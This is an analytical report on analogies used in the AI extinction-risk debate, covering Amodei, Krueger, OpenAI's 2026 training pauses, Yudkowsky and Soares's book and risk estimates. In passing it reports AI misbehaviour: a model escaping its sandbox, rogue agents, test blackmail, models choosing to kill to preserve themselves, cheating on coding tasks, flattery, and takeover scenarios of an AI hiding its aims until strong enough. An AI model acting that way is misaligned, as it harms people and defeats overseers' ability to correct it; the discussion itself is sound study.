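Harm might also come gradually. Krueger himself worries that people will increasingly lack any central point from which they could control AI, which is more like a long downhill slope than a cliff. On a slope, stopping late still prevents the rest of the descent. Urgency then depends on whether the train can climb back up. If people eventually lose the means to reverse the process, the moment when they lose it is effectively an edge, and probably harder to see than a cliff. Cappelen and colleagues describe this kind of "point of no return."

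### Steering instead of stopping

In April 2025 Amodei argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the forces behind AI progress are too powerful to stop, but that people can still choose what to build and in what order. He wrote, "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it." A month later he made the same point using a train. Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying that nobody can step in front of the train and stop it, but that people can "steer it 10 degrees in a different direction". In that interview, published in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), he was talking about unemployment rather than extinction, and warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs.

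The worked example is weak in treating the 30 percent chance of a cliff as fixed, because steering could change it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that the risk depends on how carefully developers train their systems, how well they can see inside them, and whether they hold back a model when something looks wrong. If better choices cut the chance of a cliff from 30 percent to 15, the loss from each year of delay would fall from 1.5 points to 0.75.

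Halving the speed would also reduce the yearly risk to 0.75 percentage points, but the train would still face the full 30 percent if it travelled the whole route. Slowing down only postpones that risk unless people use the extra time to steer better or see further.

To steer in fog, a driver has to know which way to turn. In 2025 Amodei hoped that interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, would provide that knowledge. He bet that within five to ten years researchers would have something like a medical scan that could reveal a model's tendency to deceive or seek power. But he also thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. On those estimates, the scan might not be ready until years after steering mattered most.

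By September 2026, the acceleration Amodei saw and the Hugging Face incident had convinced him that AI development had to slow down. In November he wrote that steering was no longer enough, and that developers also had to reduce their speed to get through the most dangerous stretch. He still considers a halt or a pause infeasible and undesirable because of AI's benefits, the danger that authoritarian states would build it first, and his belief that people can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it ever lost that belief. He and Krueger now agree that the train is going too fast but disagree about whether it should stop.

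### The brakes in 2026

Several events of 2026 bear on how well the brakes on Krueger's train work. The companies involved didn't use this analogy, so applying it to these events is this report's interpretation.

In August, after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, OpenAI paused some of its training and moved resources to safety work (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). In late September, as reports of rogue agents mounted, the company said it had paused training of its latest models (The Korea Herald, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models*). Days later it confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

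A leading developer can therefore stop, at least for a while, even during a race. That counts against Amodei's 2025 claim that nobody could stop the bus. But these were brief stops by one company. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, less than two months after it shelved the earlier model.

A company that stops alone can also lose ground to its rivals. OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Earlier that month its chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff that he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rival companies. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, notes that agreement could be difficult. Customers wanted more from OpenAI even as it considered a pause. The same article reports that the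 company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because demand for its Astra model was straining its computing capacity.

On November 30 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. A company could pass each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the two still call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", so their plan would control the speed of development rather than halt it. They want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, much as a train's safe speed depends on how far the driver can see.

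The proposal leaves out much of what it would need to work. As Constantin points out, it doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies complied, or what would happen to a company that didn't.

A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did propose that the industry use perplexity to measure progress, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training, and a lower score is better. Pachocki also published OpenAI's own scores. He acknowledged that they would give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*), but thought the need for shared safety measures was more important.

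Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published the company's figures and offered to work on shared measures, but saw three drawbacks in using this measure as a limit. It leaves out much of what makes models capable, companies could easily game it, and it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and write code. A company could stay within the limit and still make its models much more capable.

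In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated the size of that gap by studying models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on an index of general ability rose about 52 percent as fast as they did among the best downloadable models overall, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 35 to 75 percent. If this held for the leading companies too, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. In the 20-year example, each year of delay would then mean a loss of about 0.8 points instead of 1.5. Ivanov warns that the result may not carry over, especially if a cap leaves companies with no other way to improve their models. Kaplan's third drawback is a reason to take that warning seriously.

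Another question is who should control the brakes. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but doubts that the industry should regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race that its chief executive wants to slow. Amodei does want governments involved, and proposes legislation that would put outside evaluators inside AI companies and set speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves.

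Krueger wants governments, above all those of the United States and China, to apply the brakes. Merion West reports that he considers ending the production of advanced AI chips the most robust way to stop the race. Inspectors could then count chip factories instead of debating measures of model performance such as perplexity. So far the two governments have done much less. Amodei welcomes White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which might help each side see risks earlier but would not slow either of them down.

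## The friend lifting a vial of poison

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want governments to stop the race to superintelligence altogether. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the first organisations in AI safety, and Soares is its president. Their 2025 book has a title that sounds like a statement of certainty: *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They explain how they meant it on the book's website, in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*

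They write that the title "isn't intended to communicate complete certitude". They mean it the way someone would mean "Don't drink that! You'll die!" when shouting to a friend who is lifting a vial of poison. They grant that the friend might reach a hospital, where a genius doctor might invent an "unprecedented miracle cure" that left the friend alive but paralysed from the neck down. They think this possibility strengthens the case against drinking, because even the miracle is a bad outcome.

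Within a few lines, they add two more disasters. They say our loved ones will die, "with very high probability", unless the international community keeps the AI industry from "driving off a cliff". They then compare debating ever less likely ways to survive to playing philosophical games on the deck of the Titanic as an "extremely obvious iceberg" draws closer. The alternative, they conclude, is to "try to steer".

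The poison and Titanic analogies imply different responses. There is no safe way to drink poison, but a ship can steer around an iceberg and continue to New York. Yudkowsky and Soares don't want AI companies to continue by a safer route, at least until the science is far better. The Titanic analogy therefore fits Amodei's 2025 plan to steer the bus better than it fits their own plan.

### A warning without a number

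The vial analogy helps explain why the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a conditional warning. "You'll die!" is short for "if you drink that, you'll die". Someone who shouts it isn't predicting that the friend will drink, and the warning has worked if nobody dies. Some critics have missed this, including Zack Robinson, a member of the trust that helps oversee Anthropic, who complained that the book treats doom as a foregone conclusion. In *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz replies that contingent predictions don't work that way.

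The book's full thesis has further conditions, which Jakub Kraus (2025) quotes in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for the website Lawfare. The thesis is that everyone will die if anybody builds superintelligence using "anything remotely like current techniques" and anything like the present understanding of AI. A scientific breakthrough could therefore make superintelligence safe without proving the thesis wrong.

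Nobody expects a person shouting "Don't drink that! You'll die!" to include a percentage, but the two halves of the warning need different amounts of support. "Don't drink that!" is good advice if there is even a small chance that the vial contains poison. "You'll die!" is a prediction, and it implies that the speaker knows what is in the vial. A person who was only 20 percent sure would more naturally say "That might be poison!"

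### What the vial takes for granted

The speaker can know the poison is deadly because people have died from such poisons and toxicologists have measured the lethal doses. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so Yudkowsky and Soares have to argue from theory and from weaker systems. In Bartha's terms, the link between swallowing and dying is clear in the source, but people dispute the corresponding link in the target, between building a superintelligence and everyone dying. Because the analogy assumes that link, it illustrates Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion without giving any reason to believe it.

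Kraus summarises the reasons they give in the rest of the book. Developers grow AI systems rather than design them, by adjusting billions of numbers whose combined effect nobody can interpret. Training a system to succeed also trains it to behave as if it wants things, much as a chess program defends its queen. Its goals may differ from those its developers intended, just as people crave ice cream although evolution favoured survival and reproduction. A superintelligence with strange goals would have little use for humans, and would defeat them as easily as a modern army would defeat a cavalry regiment from 1825. These steps deserve to be taken seriously, but none of them is as well established as the fact that cyanide can kill.

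The friend also gains nothing by drinking, whereas AI developers expect enormous benefits. A closer comparison would be a man about to treat his severe migraines with a compound that nobody has tried. One chemist predicts from its structure that it will kill him, and others think it probably won't. "Don't drink that!" may still be the right advice, but the man would want to know how good the chemist's theory is and whether a laboratory could test the compound first.

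The friend loses nothing by putting down the vial. Yudkowsky and Soares propose an international treaty that would monitor most high-performance AI chips and shut down all research that could lead to superintelligence. The analogy leaves out the sacrifices this would require, though they may be worth making.

The vial also kills only the person who drinks it, whereas *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone, whoever built it. A friend who learns that the vial contains poison has every reason to put it down, but a company that stops building AI may expect a rival to build it anyway and kill them both. The analogy therefore leaves out the main reason that stopping is hard.

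### When anyone will drink

Someone who sees a friend lift a vial of poison has a few seconds to act, but the book's title doesn't specify when anyone will build superintelligence. According to Kraus, the authors spend little time on forecasts and insist only that the technology "will predictably be developed at some point".

Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, separates the title's claim from the book's claims that humanity may plausibly build superintelligence with something like modern methods and that people should take dramatic action to stop until they have better ones. He says the authors regard the title as "an easy call", but not the question of whether humanity will build such an AI soon.

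Someone who expects superintelligence to be a century away could therefore fully accept the title's claim and feel little urgency. The vial analogy makes the danger look immediate, but showing that it is immediate requires a separate argument about timing.

In its review of the book, the blog Astral Codex Ten considers a sceptic who might say that smarter-than-human AI will be slow to arrive, slow to spread through the economy and slow to overtake human power, so the danger is a century or more away. The review calls this a reasonable answer, but says it is hard to choose figures that put the chance of the full disaster within the next decade below 5 to 10 percent. If that estimate is right, it is a stronger reason to act now than the book's title.

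Yudkowsky has not always limited himself to the conditional claim. In a 2022 post, ostensibly an April Fool's joke, he called survival "unattainable". Kraus reports that he also told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5 percent chance of being killed by AI. That figure can be right only if somebody is almost certain to build a lethal AI within Roose's lifetime, so in terms of the analogy, Yudkowsky was predicting that the friend will drink the poison soon.

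### A risk of 2.6 percent

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog agrees that the danger is serious but puts the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI at 2.6 percent. Harms, who discussed the estimate with him, lists the five ways the blogger thinks humanity might escape. The probability given for each escape assumes that the ones before it have failed.

| Escape | Chance that it works | Chance that it fails |
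|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds AI that could seize power | 10% | 0.9 |
| Ordinary training on human feedback makes it safe | 70% | 0.3 |
| Researchers find better alignment methods in time | 70% | 0.3 |
| A near miss leads people to shut it down and ban it | 60% | 0.4 |
| The AI is unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 0.8 |

Disaster requires all five to fail, so the risk is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or about 2.6 percent. Bentham's Bulldog calls a risk of that size insane and wants the world to do much more about it.

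The authors avoid stating their own figure, but it is far higher. Astral Codex Ten estimates that MIRI's probability is around 95 to 99 percent. Harms guesses that Yudkowsky is about 99 percent sure of an existential catastrophe if somebody builds a strong superintelligence without any breakthrough in alignment, but stresses that Yudkowsky doesn't stand behind that number.

Part of the gap comes from answering different questions. The title is about what happens if somebody builds the AI, so the first factor doesn't belong in an estimate of whether the title is true. Without it, the risk is 2.9 percent. Harms also objects to counting the shutdown as evidence against the book, since a ban after a near miss would mean humanity had heeded the warning. If nobody stepped in, Bentham's Bulldog's remaining figures would give 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.8, or 7.2 percent, which is nearly three times his headline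 number but still far below 95 percent.

### Does multiplying stages mislead?

Yudkowsky has a name for what he thinks goes wrong in such calculations: the multiple-stage fallacy. Harms gives its three parts and believes that Bentham's Bulldog falls for all of them:

- people don't revise their later estimates enough after assuming that an earlier stage went badly
- they overlook other routes to the same outcome
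- they prefer middling probabilities, so that a long enough list of stages makes almost anything look unlikely

The complaint about revising estimates is the strongest. Bentham's Bulldog says his figures already allow for the earlier failures. But he expects better alignment methods to work partly because developers can direct a model's drives through reinforcement learning, and by that stage of the calculation, such training has already failed.

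An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose alignment is either easy, so that any serious method has a 90 percent chance of working, or hard, so that any such method has a 10 percent chance. Someone who gives ordinary training a 70 percent chance must then be 75 percent sure that alignment is easy. If ordinary training fails, their confidence that alignment is easy should drop to 25 percent, and the chance that better methods will work falls from 70 percent to 30. Using 30 percent in Bentham's Bulldog's calculation raises the total from 2.6 percent to about 6.

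Harms mentions other routes to disaster: people who use a well-behaved superintelligence to commit some horrific act, a single rogue system among many safe ones, and a gradual loss of human power without any takeover. So 2.6 percent is not the total risk from AI, and Bentham's Bulldog never presented it as the total. He gives misuse a separate 8 percent, which brings his total to roughly one in ten. Someone deciding whether to build superintelligence should use that total.

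The psychologist Gary Marcus raised a similar point about the book's story of Sable, an AI that takes over the world. He objected that Sable has to develop biological weapons, blackmail people and avoid detection, and that a series of improbable steps is very unlikely to succeed. Mowshowitz answers that Sable doesn't need every step to work, because it tries several plans at once and keeps others in reserve. That is a good reply as long as a failed attempt doesn't expose the AI to people who can still switch it off.

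The objection to middling probabilities is a warning about human habits, and can't show that any particular estimate is wrong. The habit can also push estimates the other way, because dividing the path to an outcome into many steps makes that outcome look unlikely, whether it is disaster or survival. Harms imagines dividing the next hundred years into single years and giving humanity a 99 percent chance of surviving superintelligence in each, which leaves a 63 percent chance that it kills everyone.

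Harms uses this second method himself. He says a near miss would save humanity only if the AI is frightening, people notice, they unite against it, they win, and they ban the technology more or less permanently. If each of these five conditions has an 80 percent chance, the chance of rescue is 33 percent, not 60.

If we accept both this figure and the correction for hard alignment, the total risk comes to about 10 percent. That is four times Bentham's Bulldog's original estimate, so the objections seriously weaken his case. They give much less support to Yudkowsky and Soares's estimate. For the risk to reach 95 percent once somebody has built the AI, each of the other four escapes would need, on average, an almost 99 percent chance of failing. This could be true if a single cause would defeat them all, as a master key opens every door in a building. Yudkowsky and Soares think that superintelligence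 is such a cause, but they have to show that separately, because a fallacy in Bentham's Bulldog's arithmetic isn't evidence for it.

Harms would rather use only two stages, whether humanity builds superintelligence and, if it does, whether things still turn out fine. This avoids most of the errors above, but it combines everything people disagree about into one number. He thinks anyone who puts the chance of doom in the second stage below 5 percent is overconfident or uninformed.

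### Whether a flat claim can leave confidence open

Harms also defends the book by saying that critics of the authors' confidence are attacking a claim it doesn't make. Its thesis is that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with modern methods, not that readers should be more than 90 percent sure of this. The authors became so pessimistic because they searched for solutions for many years and found none, and Harms thinks a lay reader who becomes equally pessimistic after one short book has made a mistake.

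A mechanic with 30 years' experience may be certain that a car's brakes are about to fail. The driver, who lacks that experience, can take the warning seriously without being as sure.

But when people state something flatly, others usually assume they are sure of it. If a forecaster said "It will rain tomorrow" and later explained that she had meant a 60 percent chance, her listeners would feel misled. Yudkowsky and Soares really are close to certain, so their title doesn't misrepresent what they believe. But it conveys their full confidence, while the book gives readers only part of the evidence behind it. If Harms is right about what readers should conclude, the title claims more than the book's case supports.

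The vial analogy makes urgency harder to separate from certainty, because we know the vial contains poison. A friend lifting a vial of unknown liquid would be a better analogy for someone who is 60 percent sure of the danger.

Some readers do manage it. In *The title is reasonable*, Raemon (2025) thinks the title is "probably true" but is less confident than the book's authors. Mowshowitz considers them overconfident but says the book is careful not to rely on that confidence. Both already knew the debate well, whereas a newcomer has much less to check the title against.

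### Why the number matters for policy

The philosopher William MacAskill thinks it matters a great deal for what to do whether the risk is 10 percent or 99, though either would be appalling. He describes the risk of an AI takeover as "high, but not extremely high (e.g. 1%-40%)", and recommends an "everything and the kitchen sink" approach. It would combine many technical and political measures that each help a little, including ways to slow down the period when AI systems rapidly improve their successors. According to Mowshowitz's summary, MacAskill's review of the book calls the proposed ban unlikely to happen, possibly unhelpful and a distraction from other work.

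Some arithmetic shows why people who differ in how confident they are of disaster favour different policies. Suppose modest measures would halve the odds of disaster. If the risk is 20 percent, the odds are 1 to 4, and halving them to 1 to 8 cuts the risk to 11 percent, a gain of nine percentage points. If the risk is 99 percent, the odds are 99 to 1, and halving them still leaves a risk of 98 percent. The same measures therefore look excellent to MacAskill but almost worthless to Yudkowsky and Soares. Astral Codex Ten reports that MIRI sees such incremental work as like wearing a hard hat to protect against an asteroid.

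That is also their best reply to him. If they believe that only a ban would work, recommending anything less would be dishonest, and Mowshowitz defends them on this ground. He also suggests that calling a ban unlikely helps to make it unlikely. Both points are fair reasons for the authors to say what they think, but they don't show that the authors' view is correct. MacAskill worries about readers who accept the diagnosis, decide that a ban will never happen and give up.

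Events since then have helped MacAskill's case a little. Amodei and the leaders of OpenAI now support limits on the pace of development, so measures short of a ban have powerful backers that they lacked in 2025. He and the authors still disagree about whether those measures would be enough.

### Three open questions

Kraus finds the book's case "vivid and intriguing" but not conclusive, because it depends on three questions that Kraus thinks the authors haven't settled. The authors answer all three in the book or on its website.

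| Question | Kraus's doubt | The authors' reply |
|---|---|---|
| How hard is alignment? | AI systems too weak to be dangerous might help researchers solve it | An AI able to find the solution would be too dangerous to trust, and people can't tell good proposals from bad ones |
| Would a misaligned AI win? | Tighter security and monitoring by other AI systems could stop it | It would find strategies nobody expects, and the other AI systems might side with it |
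| What will happen first? | Visible harm could alarm the public and lead governments to act | Humanity "isn't great at responding to shocks", and methods that work on weak systems may fail on strong ones |

The reply about judging proposals is more persuasive than it first appears. Harms quotes Yudkowsky's observation that people spent a decade unable to decide whether he or the researcher Paul Christiano was right about alignment, even though both were honest. People could hardly expect to do better at judging an AI that might be lying. Harms adds that checking most of a proposal isn't enough, since a single bad step invalidates a proof.

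However, checking an answer can sometimes be far easier than finding it. The Riemann hypothesis went unproved for more than 160 years, but certifying the Lean proof took only a day. Nobody knows how to write "this AI will never turn on us" as a statement that a computer can check, though. Until somebody does, the Lean proof gives hope mainly for the parts of alignment that researchers can state precisely.

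The same hypothesis appears in the book, where Sable can solve it by the end of training. Yet Sable's developers do no real safety testing, there is no meaningful regulation, and nobody suspects AI of the cyberattacks and plague that follow. Kraus objected in December 2025 that the world would surely have changed by the time an AI was that capable. Less than a year later a model had helped to prove the hypothesis, and he turned out to be largely right. OpenAI had paused training and shelved a model after safety tests, and rogue AI agents were in the news. But the authors had predicted that people would notice shocks and respond badly to them. At the end of November AI companies were still discussing what to measure, and no treaty was in sight.

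Neither side of the debate has much evidence about how a contest between humans and a misaligned AI would go. Kraus points out that people could strengthen each obstacle Sable overcomes. The authors could answer that people would have to do so in advance, and that the AI could look for whatever they had missed.

### Stories and evidence

Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu founded Mechanize, a company that builds AI for automating work. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), they argue that the book offers almost no evidence for its case. They note that nearly every chapter opens with an allegory or is itself a story. The chapter with the main argument for misalignment includes an 800-word dialogue between two aliens and more than 1,400 words about an imaginary AI company, but practically no research on real systems.

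Harms says the book does contain simple arguments, but spends many more words on intuitions because newcomers need those most. Yudkowsky and Soares also give six kinds of evidence on the website. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in a test, and in a hypothetical scenario several models chose to kill a person to preserve themselves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks, and Grok called itself "MechaHitler". ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update, and chatbots have driven some users to delusion or suicide. Yudkowsky and Soares say this is what one would expect if training gives AI systems strange drives that mostly, but not entirely, coincide with being helpful.

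Barnett and the other Mechanize founders reply that blackmail, cheating, flattery and antisemitism are human behaviour, not alien. They point out that millions of people use AI systems every day in situations that the training never covered, and rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everybody. The writers they are answering don't accept this as evidence of safety, because developers trained the systems over and over until they sounded friendly. The founders argue that this response makes the theory impossible to refute. A coworker's homemade cookies could be part of a plot to poison the whole office, they write, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence.

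The cookie analogy has the same weakness as the vial analogy. We trust a coworker's cookies because we know a lot about coworkers, and we fear the vial because we know a lot about poison. In both analogies the reader already knows what the food or drink contains, but the dispute is over which of the two a superintelligence resembles.

The book's other main argument is that engineers will get only one try. They can test an AI while it is too weak to kill everyone, but their methods then have to work on the first AI that is strong enough to. Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect a sharp break between the two. Microsoft, for instance, is too powerful for anyone to switch off but far too weak to conquer the world. AI systems will probably pass through a similar middle range, where people can find faults and correct them, as OpenAI did between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

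They expect developers to sip from the vial and stop if they feel ill. The analogy omits this option, since it allows only for swallowing or refusing. But sipping is safe only if the poison causes symptoms before the dose is fatal. Somebody who eats a death cap mushroom can feel well for hours while it destroys the liver. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI is similarly dangerous, because a system clever enough to take over would also know to behave well until it could. On the website they compare such systems to captive dragons that wait until they are fully grown, however long that takes, and then roast their owners. Barnett and colleagues answer that dragons don't exist, so nobody can learn from them whether raising one slowly would help.

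The charge that the theory can't be tested is partly fair, since the authors count bad behaviour as support and discount good behaviour. But the "human drives" theory that Barnett and colleagues offer instead is hard to test for much the same reason. People have lied, cheated, schemed and killed for most goals, so almost anything an AI did wrong would count as human. Their theory isn't very comforting either. Barnett and colleagues stress that such behaviour is rare in both chatbots and people, but an office can survive a rare bad coworker because everyone else can stop him.

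## The plane with a one-in-ten chance of crashing

Someone who shouts that a vial contains poison has to be nearly sure of it, but someone who states the chance of disaster can give a warning with much less confidence. In a March 2023 talk transcribed by The Singju Post, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, founders of the Center for Humane Technology, said that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction from our inability to control AI. They compared this to boarding a plane when half the engineers who made it say there is a 10 percent chance that "everybody goes down".

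Raskin repeated the comparison on NBC that month. The presenter, Lester Holt, replied "Leave me at the gate!", according to the transcript in *Video Link*. The comparison then opened a New York Times essay, *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, in which Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023) wrote that technology companies were in a race "to put all of humanity on that plane".

The comparison returned in September 2026, after an Anthropic researcher resigned and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, supported him and put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10 percent. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* asked readers to imagine sitting on a plane before takeoff while Boeing's head of safety puts the risk of catastrophe from the company's future planes at 10 percent and admits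 that nobody there has worked out how to prevent it.

The Boeing version fits AI better in one respect. A passenger could happily take today's flight and still want Boeing to stop work on the next model, just as someone can use a chatbot and oppose building superintelligence. But Holt's reply brings out a difference that both versions omit, which is that an airline passenger can refuse to board, while nobody can opt out of a system that endangers everyone. That strengthens the case for outside control, since most of the people at risk never agreed to take it.

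### How small a risk deserves attention

A passenger who expects the plane to land safely still has good reason not to board. Bentham's Bulldog, the blogger who puts the risk from misaligned AI at 2.6 percent, makes the same point by comparing the whole world's current situation to riding in a car driven by a ten-year-old who has never driven before. He guesses that such a ride would carry about a 3 percent risk of death.

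The comparison helps readers grasp a number that might otherwise sound negligible. But the 3 percent for the child is also a guess, and much of the alarm comes from imagining a child at the wheel. An expert driver on an icy mountain road might be just as dangerous, and passengers would be far less outraged. The analogy also has an obvious remedy, which is to let an adult drive, whereas nobody has yet shown that anyone can control a superintelligence safely.

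In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price, a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argues for the general principle that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less probable it must be before people can safely ignore it. He was answering a *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about AI doomsday when AI already poses other risks. Critics in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* similarly complain that speculation about the future distracts from discrimination, privacy and labour rights. Price replies that regulators need to deal with both kinds of risk.

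He also argues that people who dismiss the danger need stronger evidence than people who warn of it, because if AI might kill everyone, wrongly dismissing the danger would be by far the worse mistake. Emergency rooms similarly accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, and criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent.

Commercial aviation has roughly 100,000 flights a day and about three serious accidents a year, so the risk is about one in 10 million per flight. Price suggests this figure as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from species-threatening AI.

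His principle isn't enough to justify that limit. Emergency doctors investigate almost every case of chest pain, but they don't operate on every patient, because surgery is much more dangerous and expensive than a test. Similarly, a small chance of extinction can justify research and monitoring without justifying giving up a technology. Whether to accept a risk also depends on what people would gain by taking it, which Price doesn't discuss.

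### "We should take the plunge"

The economist Tyler Cowen drew almost the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. In a 2023 post on his blog, Marginal Revolution, he argued that nobody can predict the long-term effects of a radical new technology. Nobody foresaw what the printing press or fossil fuels would bring, he wrote, and people were right, on the whole, to go ahead with fire. He thought it was easier to imagine destruction than to see how a complicated future would fit together, so people who think about AI for long enough talk themselves into pessimism. He called existential risk from AI "a distant possibility", like every other future, and concluded that "we should take the plunge".

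Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to reason that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. He imagines astronomers spotting a 100-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth. We would have no idea what it would do, and we wouldn't find that comforting.

Alexander looks for a better version of Cowen's argument and rejects three candidates. The first is that people have made perhaps a hundred major inventions since they began farming and none has killed humanity, so the risk is near zero. Alexander answers that more intelligent species have replaced their predecessors about a dozen times in human evolution, which would put the risk near 100 percent. The second is that extinction is only one of a hundred possible outcomes, but an alien ship is no safer because we can think of more things the aliens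 might want. The third is that a risk nobody has proved must be zero. Alexander compares this to doctors saying there was no evidence that the new coronavirus could spread between people, when nobody had studied the question.

Alexander is right that ignorance doesn't make anything safe, but it doesn't make anything dangerous either. He says that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a 50 percent chance. That can't be right for extinction, peaceful coexistence and a technical plateau all at once, because their probabilities would add up to 150 percent. His own estimate of 33 percent has to come from arguments about AI, and Cowen's remark about pessimism is a fair reason to discount those arguments somewhat. Cowen's examples from history are weaker support, because people could recover from the harm that fire and printing did, and nobody would be alive to record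 an invention that had killed everyone.

Alexander also complains that "distant possibility" could mean 33 percent, 5 percent or 1 percent. The difference matters because a 1 percent chance of disaster is trivial in some gambles and far too high in others.

### The break-even probability

Suppose a gamble brings a gain G if it goes well and a loss L if it goes badly, both measured against refusing it, and that the chance of its going badly is p. On average it is worth

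(1 − p) × G − p × L

The gamble's expected value is above zero only if p, the chance of disaster, is less than G/(G + L). At this break-even probability, taking the gamble and refusing it are equally good.

| Size of the loss | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| Equal to the gain (L = G) | 50% |
| 9 times the gain (L = 9G) | 10% |
| 99 times the gain (L = 99G) | 1% |

In the poison analogy, a glass of water has a 10 percent chance of containing poison. A slightly thirsty woman could drink it or walk to the tap, so drinking it saves her a walk worth perhaps ten cents. If she values her life at $10 million, the loss is 100 million times the gain, and the break-even probability is about one in 100 million. She should refuse the glass whether the chance of poison is 10 percent, 1 percent or one in a million. The analogy feels decisive because she gains almost nothing by drinking, so nobody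 has to argue about the exact probability.

The gain from a plane trip is larger. If the trip is worth $1,000 to her, she should refuse to fly when the chance of a crash is above about one in 10,000. A 10 percent chance is still a thousand times that limit.

People claim much larger benefits for AI than a plane trip offers. Harari and colleagues accept that AI could help to defeat cancer, discover lifesaving drugs and solve climate and energy crises, but they argue that the height of this "skyscraper of benefits" doesn't matter if the foundation collapses. That is true, but at a 10 percent risk the foundation holds nine times out of ten, and in those cases the size of the benefits matters a great deal.

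A crude calculation in lives shows how much the break-even probability of disaster depends on the assumptions. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose safe superintelligence would prevent half of those deaths for ten years, saving 300 million lives, while a disaster would kill all eight billion people now alive. The break-even probability is then 0.3/8.3, or 3.6 percent. If the benefits lasted 30 years, it would be about 10 percent. If they lasted ten years but the loss also included eight billion people who would never be born, it would be 1.8 percent.

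These thresholds fall in the same range as many estimates of P(doom). Unlike the woman with the glass, someone deciding about AI therefore has to care whether the risk is 2 percent or 10. The calculation also assumes that it is acceptable to trade some lives for others. Someone who thinks no company has the right to gamble with the lives of people who never consented could refuse even when the average outcome is good. Others think refusing would itself be deadly, and compare AI to surgery instead of a flight.

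A company's own threshold may be much higher, because its owners would keep a large share of the gain but bear only a tiny share of a loss that fell on everyone.

### Where the 10 percent came from

The number in the original plane comparison comes from a 2022 survey by AI Impacts, a research group. Its lead researcher, Katja Grace, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2022 survey went to people who had published at two major AI conferences, whether or not they worked for a leading AI company, but Harari and colleagues described the respondents as more than 700 academics and researchers "behind the leading artificial intelligence companies".

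The 700 didn't all answer the same question, either. The survey randomly assigns people different versions of its questions, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. In 2022 one version asked about extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, from "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and the median of its 162 answers was 10 percent. A more general version asked about the same outcome from "future AI advances", and the median of its 149 answers was 5 percent. Harris and Raskin mentioned the inability to control AI in their talk, but left it out of the newspaper essay.

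The pattern is odd because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so the narrower question should have produced the lower number. In 2023, with many more respondents, the median was again 10 percent for the question about control and 5 percent for the general one.

Estimates also vary widely around the average. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that 1,321 researchers answered the general question in 2023. The mean was 16.2 percent, more than three times the median, and the middle 90 percent of answers ran from 0 to 70 percent. Kauk also notes that the estimates of superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, differ from those of experts by a factor of about ten.

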